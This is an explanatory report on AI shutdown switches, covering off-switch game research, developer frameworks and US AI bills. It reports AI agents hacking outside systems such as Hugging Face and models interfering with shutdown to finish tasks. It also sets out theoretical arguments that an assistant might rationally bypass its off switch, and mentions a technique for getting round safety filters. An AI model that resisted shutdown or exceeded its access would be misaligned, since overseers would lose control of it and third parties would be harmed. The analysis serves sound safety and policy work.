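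For some kinds of danger, throttling a model can cause less disruption than shutting it down. Suppose a hospital normally sends a model 1,000 requests an hour and the developer limits it to 100. If the hospital's software can identify urgent requests and send them first, doctors still get the most important help and staff do the rest by hand. A developer can also disable a single capability. For example, when Fable 5's filters block a request, the older model Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

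Slowing or restricting a model works well against misuse by customers, since fewer or narrower answers mean less misuse, but it works badly against an agent that is attacking other computers. An agent running at a tenth of its normal speed takes ten hours to do an hour's work, which leaves more time to respond but does not stop the attack.

Staged shutdown also requires a developer to sort its customers in advance. Applying the same limit to a hospital and a games company protects neither, and a developer may not know which customers are hospitals when they reach it through a cloud company or a reseller. An order meant to spare only hospitals could easily end with everyone losing access, as happened in June.

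Targeted fixes also take time to build. Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. This filter would have been far less disruptive than withdrawing the models, but it was not ready on 12 June, and the models were unavailable for more than two weeks. When a danger is moving quickly, it probably makes more sense to stop everything and restore service in stages, starting with essential users, than to begin with a slowdown and hope that it is enough.

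### Would a capable system let people switch it off?

All of this assumes that the model does not resist. Some researchers doubt that more capable systems will cooperate. They argue that even a system with no fear of death would have reason to resist, because being turned off would stop it from achieving almost any goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The shutdown problem* (2024), a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, supports the worry with three theorems. They suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to stop someone from pressing their shutdown button, or try to get someone to press it, even when they have to give something up to do so.

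Russell and three colleagues had earlier proposed a way around the problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper describes a robot that is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch. It can tell a human its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

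Suppose the robot assigns a 0.6 probability that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. Switching off is worth 0.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Wait for a human who judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
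| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, which is the expected loss the human prevents by blocking a bad action. Because the robot's objective is what is good for the human, that objective gives it a reason to leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the action could, by the robot's estimate, turn out either good or bad.

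The robot has a reason to wait only because it is uncertain about the action's value. If it were sure the action was worth +10, waiting would gain it nothing, and any chance that the human would block the action by mistake would make waiting worse than acting.

The human's judgement matters just as much. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*. At an error rate of 20% that is 4, still better than acting, but at 40% it is 2, the same as acting. If the robot is instead 99% sure the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so the robot should wait only if the human is wrong less than 1% of the time. In this simple version, the robot defers only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is.

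Sometimes people would want that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. They also modelled human error more realistically, with mistakes becoming rarer as the stakes rise, and found the same conflict between the robot's confidence and the human's reliability. Making the robot doubt everything does not solve this, because a robot too unsure of what people want becomes ineffective.

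The result therefore depends on several assumptions. The robot must aim at the human's good and be properly uncertain about what that is. The human must judge well, and asking the human must have no drawbacks. The human must also know everything relevant that the robot knows, which is the hardest assumption to defend for an advanced model.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that last assumption and found that a system trying to help a perfectly rational human may still do best by avoiding the switch. In their example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

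| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0. The average result is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The assistant can do better by waiting only when it has the newer code and running the older code without asking, since the worst outcome with the older code is −1. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So a helpful assistant sometimes bypasses the human, even though both want the same thing.

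If the assistant told the human which code it has, she could allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could safely leave every decision to her. Garber and colleagues confirmed that full communication solves the problem. Partial communication may not solve it, and in some cases it makes the assistant defer less. Partial communication is the realistic case, because an advanced model that had read a million lines of code could not explain everything it knew to an engineer deciding whether to switch it off.

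The result can fail in other ways. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that programmers' errors in describing what people might want can remove the robot's reason to obey. He argued for systems whose obedience depends on one small component that people can check. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, pointed out that a robot might mishear or misread the human's answer, which has the same effect in the arithmetic above as a wrong answer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) is more supportive. It proves that when the human is imperfect, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty alone does not guarantee that it will.

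These papers concern how a system ought to be built and do not predict what Claude or ChatGPT would do. Neth noted that nothing in the design of current models obviously corresponds to a rule for maximising expected value. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, found that some leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown to finish a task, while others complied.

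### What developers say they can do

After the June withdrawal, Anthropic began drafting a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating the severity of methods that bypass a model's safeguards. The framework would score each method on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. For the most severe cases, such as a method that attackers were already using to cripple power grids, Anthropic promised to start "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also said it was creating a team to watch for reports around the clock.

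This promise is useful, but a mitigation could be a new filter rather than a shutdown. It also takes effect only once Anthropic agrees that the case is severe, which was the point in dispute in June. It covers people misusing a model and does not clearly apply to a model acting on its own.

Google DeepMind has addressed that second danger more directly, extending its safety framework in September 2025 to cover models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. But a company can publish the safety plan that California's SB 53 requires without saying how quickly it could stop every copy of a model or showing that it has ever practised doing so.

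Microsoft has gone furthest in setting rules for the models themselves. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability and above finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must let a task fail rather than work around its rules. If OpenAI's agents had followed the second rule in July, they would have left Hugging Face alone. But training a model to follow a rule reliably is much harder than writing one, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. It plans to revise the code and use it to guide development from 2027.

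## What happened to AI legislation in Congress afterwards?

Congress appears to have passed no AI safety law between Kennedy's request and early December 2026. The House had already left for the elections, and the Senate followed about two weeks later. Before the Senate left, Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass a different AI bill, and Ted Cruz objected. President Trump meanwhile signed a voluntary agreement with the companies. On 3 November voters gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, which improves the prospects for AI bills, but Trump can still veto them.

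### The stalled Senate talks

When Kennedy made his request, the Senate AI bill with the best chance of becoming law had not yet been introduced. Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, was negotiating it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the majority leader. Together they had a committee, control of floor time and support from both parties, all of which Kennedy lacked.

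On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go, though it was still the most likely route to a law that year.

Senators were discussing a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The proposal would have let the commerce secretary ask AI developers to prove that they were taking such steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Reuters report that relied on a Senate aide and a lobbyist. A duty like this doesn't list particular safeguards, so a company might not find out what "reasonable" meant until the government challenged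 it. A working shutdown switch would probably count as a reasonable step for an advanced model, since the leading companies already have one.

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said the negotiators did not "yet have bipartisan agreement". Any markup, the committee meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it, would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. Cruz said the delay frustrated him.

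State laws were probably one sticking point. Later that day, Cruz said federal AI standards had to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state rules. Many Democrats want to keep those rules, and in 2025 nearly every Republican senator also voted against a ten-year ban on them.

### Hawley's testing bill and Sanders's ban

Josh Hawley's bipartisan bill was formally further along, because he had already introduced it. The day before Kennedy's request, Hawley and his Democratic partner on the bill, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The bill does not appear to have received one.

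The subjects Stanciuc listed for the bill (national security, civil liberties and protections for workers) match those of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. If it is the same bill, or an update of it, its main provisions are as follows:

- The Department of Energy would run a testing programme for models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.
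- Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, which could include a model's weights.
- A developer could not release a model until it had complied, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules.
- The department would use the results to draft a plan for permanent federal oversight and send it to Congress.

The testers would look for signs that people could lose control of a model, and might check whether it resisted being turned off. The 2025 act does not require a shutdown switch.

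Hawley argued in a Washington Post article on 29 September that testing should be compulsory before AI models are released, and he said he was planning another bill on the companies' legal liability, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

The bill Bernie Sanders unveiled on 23 September would go much further than Kennedy's. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Sanders's approach makes more sense than Kennedy's for anyone who thinks a superintelligent system would defeat its shutdown switch.

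A ban is harder to enforce, though. Before a developer finishes training a model, someone has to decide whether it will have the banned capabilities, and developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do. A department with expert inspectors might be able to do this, but Congress would have to create and fund it first. Trump was probably less likely to sign this proposal than any other that autumn.

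On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage and asked Congress to write the new term into law (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If Congress did so, a ban on "superintelligence" would have to define the term carefully to avoid banning ordinary chatbots.

### Warner's request on 29 September

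That same Tuesday, Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 by unanimous consent. Like Kennedy's bill, it was new, and it did not yet have a number. Brian Schatz, who had blocked Kennedy's resolution on senators' pay in March, was a cosponsor.

The bill would have created an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department, with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers. Roll Call listed these further duties for the developers of advanced models:

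- give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before releasing it;
- put safety plans in place;
- report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

Warner said he had pared the bill down as far as possible, but it was stricter in one respect than the Secure AI Development Act he had proposed in July. The July bill combined compulsory government testing with voluntary incident reporting, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). After a summer of break-ins, Warner made incident reporting compulsory in the new bill.

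The reporting duty would have suited those incidents better than the 45-day rule. OpenAI never meant to release its research model, so a deadline counted back from a release date would never have arrived. The board's power to set security controls might have covered such models. The board could conceivably have used that power to require a shutdown switch and regular tests of it, though the reported terms do not mention a switch.

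Schatz argued that companies preparing for record stock market flotations could not be trusted to put safety ahead of their share price. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said the bill could be part of a broader effort to keep AI under control. Warner claimed that he had "not talked to a single member" of either party who thought Congress should stand still. This is hard to reconcile with Kennedy's remark two weeks earlier that his fellow Republicans had no appetite for doing anything, unless many of them wanted action in principle but disliked every proposed bill.

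Cruz objected. He said he shared the concerns about safety and gave several reasons for blocking this particular bill:

- It would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He preferred a role for "independent judges".
- Federal standards also had to address the growing number of state laws.
- The United States was in an economic and ideological race with China.
- Congress should not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner", and a strong bill needed both parties.

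His worry about the Commerce Department was reasonable. In June the department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, based on evidence the company disputed. Warner's bill would have given the department a permanent role in supervising developers. However, a law can also limit officials by setting out when they may act and how a company can appeal.

Cruz's complaint about a closed process was weaker, because he was negotiating his own bill in private. He was right that Warner's bill had not been through a committee, but Cruz's own committee was an obvious place to send it, and as chairman he could have scheduled a hearing.

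### The White House accord

While senators were arguing about compulsory rules, Trump was having lunch with the heads of the companies those rules would cover. Later that day the White House released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump signed along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump also called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to Basu. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the main commitments:

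- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended;
- enough authority for oversight staff to keep models from hacking or gaining access to systems they should not reach;
- assessment by outside evaluators;
- an independent committee of each company's board of directors to review reports on those controls.

The accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. It also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. When asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he said it was "because they're outstanding people".

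None of the reported terms requires a shutdown switch. The commitment on hacking addresses what happened at Hugging Face, and outside evaluators might notice problems that a company's managers missed. But much depends on whether executives listen to their staff. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

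Participants disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made the same point. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This board is separate from Warner's AI Safety Board, which would have had legal powers over developers.

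House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not promise a particular bill. He told reporters that technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in the House task force's 2024 report on AI. His remark strengthens Kennedy's complaint about further study, because he was setting the report aside without having acted on it.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was more open to eventual rules. He doubted one meeting could settle the matter and suggested the industry might start with some form of certification, similar to international quality management standards.

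### How the two requests compare

| | Kennedy's request, 16 September | Warner's request, 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | A Republican from Louisiana | A Democrat from Virginia |
| Who objected | Rand Paul, a Republican | Ted Cruz, a Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee |
| Main requirement | A shutdown switch in advanced models | Standards set by a federal board, which would see models 45 days before release |
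| Who would be in control | The company | The board, within the Commerce Department |
| Grounds for objecting | Congress did not understand AI well enough, and the duty was too broad | Too much power for the board, no answer to state laws, and haste |
| What the objector preferred | A committee to study superintelligence | His own talks with Klobuchar and Thune |

Both objectors said they took the risks seriously but complained of haste. That complaint was awkward for Cruz, who in April had attacked Paul for holding up nearly twenty Commerce Committee bills.

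Paul's objection exposed a split among Republicans. Cruz's objection was only partly a dispute between the parties. He had been working with a Democrat on his own bill, and Hawley wanted mandatory testing, which put him closer to Warner than to Cruz. Democrats were also divided. Klobuchar was seeking a compromise with Cruz, while Warner and Schatz asked the Senate to pass something else. Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wanted a ban.

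Unanimous consent requires a bill to satisfy every senator, so changes that win over one senator can lose another. If Warner had won Cruz over by overriding state AI laws, Paul might have objected, since he had asked Thune in 2025 to drop the ban on state regulation. Several Democrats might have objected too. Narrowing the bill to please Paul could have left it too weak for its own sponsors. Any significant AI bill, however carefully drafted, seems very unlikely to pass the Senate this way in 2026.

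Warner's bill might have done better in an ordinary vote. Less contested bills were still getting through that week, including two of Warner's own, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Warner was running for re-election and had made AI a defining issue of his campaign, Axios reported. He made his request five weeks before the election. On 1 October he promised to keep pushing for the bill, but he expected Congress to be away until after the election. Schatz thought the Senate should return early if AI caused a catastrophe, and otherwise take up the subject in the lame-duck session.

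### The November election

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November and take control when the 120th Congress begins in January 2027. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said voters had sent "an overwhelming message rejecting Big Tech" (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). His group's poll found that 81% of voters wanted candidates who supported AI safety. Most people tell pollsters they support safety, so this doesn't show that the issue changed many votes. Transformer judged that AI had not decided races outside some local contests and ballot measures (November 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*).

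Transformer still thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, partly because campaign groups that favoured safety rules did well and the industry's groups did poorly. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Hearings are a safer prediction than legislation because a committee can hold them without the president's agreement.

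The change of control will most affect committees and which bills reach the floor. Cruz will no longer decide whether the Commerce Committee takes up an AI bill, and Paul will lose the chairmanship of the Homeland Security Committee. But either man can still block a unanimous consent request, and Democrats will almost certainly need some Republican votes to reach 60 on a contested bill. Kennedy and Hawley are obvious candidates to provide them.

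Before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, and in September he still opposed federal AI legislation. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes, so many Republicans would have to vote against him. Giella suggested that Trump might have to reconsider on AI because it is one of the few subjects with support in both parties. He might find it hardest to refuse a bill that wrote the accord's commitments into law, since he signed a text that raised that possibility. Such a bill would not include a shutdown switch unless Congress added one.

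### Activity after the election, and the fate of Kennedy's bill

In mid-November a series of outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, among others. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said investigators had ruled out a cyberattack. He and Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, testified to the House Homeland Security Committee on 18 November. The House's AI Kill Switch Act would have Mullin's department order shutdowns. The outages renewed calls for such controls, although there was no evidence that a rogue AI had caused them.

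By then, Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer had also introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the House. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for tracking AI agents, verifying who built and operates them, and monitoring them in real time. The standards would also cover granting and revoking agents' access to computer systems. Revoking access lets an organisation under threat carry out a partial shutdown without waiting for the developer. That ability would have been useful in July, when Hugging Face did not know whose agents were attacking it.

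Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates also preferred compulsory monitoring to a shutdown mechanism. He said the debate over shutdown switches showed "how nontechnical various people are", because models could not yet seize computers and resist being shut down. His priorities fit the summer's incidents, but a switch should be designed before models can resist it.

The lame-duck session had not produced a consensus bill by late November. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) summarised a New York Times report that efforts in both parties were gaining momentum but committees were fighting over which should lead. Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released a revised outline of their House plan, now called the FRONTIER Act, which would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat,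 wrote to the candidates for Senate majority leader and urged them to put AI safety on their agenda from the first day.

Kennedy does not appear to have repeated his request by early December. Giella described the AI Emergency Button Act as a bill Kennedy had introduced, which makes it more likely that it is formally pending, and linked to its text on his Senate website. She reported no progress since September. The House's AI Kill Switch Act does not seem to have a Senate companion, a matching bill that would let both chambers work on the same text. The House bill and Kennedy's bill will both lapse in early January.

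Paul's study committee seems to have gone no further either. The closest proposal is a resolution that Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, filed in September to create a Senate select committee on AI. According to Faisal, the committee could subpoena company executives and demand their communications and financial records. That would make it more useful than another round of voluntary meetings and avoid the quarrel over which existing committee should lead. A Senate resolution doesn't need approval from the House or the president, so this may be the easiest of the autumn's proposals for the new majority to adopt.

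### The state laws that apply in the meantime

Until Congress acts, the main American laws written specifically for developers of advanced models come from three states:

- **California's SB 53**, already in force, requires published safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents.
- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (November 2026), in *New York RAISE Act*.
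- **Illinois's SB 315** also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

California's SB 53 does not require a shutdown switch, and the main duties in the New York and Illinois laws do not include one. SB 53 does require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if they don't. A developer does not have to promise in its framework that it can stop every copy of a model within an hour, but if it did, the attorney general could seek a penalty for breaking that promise.

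Lawsuits may also put some pressure on AI developers. Duball reported that a class action in San Francisco accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law through the attack on Hugging Face, and that the plaintiffs argue the company cannot defend itself by saying its agents acted on their own. If that argument succeeds, developers will have a financial reason to detect and stop such attacks quickly, whether or not a law requires a shutdown switch.

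A federal law could weaken these state rules as well as add to them. Cruz wants national standards to deal with the state "patchwork". If those standards override state laws, supporters of a shutdown duty may have to decide whether a federal shutdown requirement is worth losing New York's 72-hour reports and Illinois's audits.
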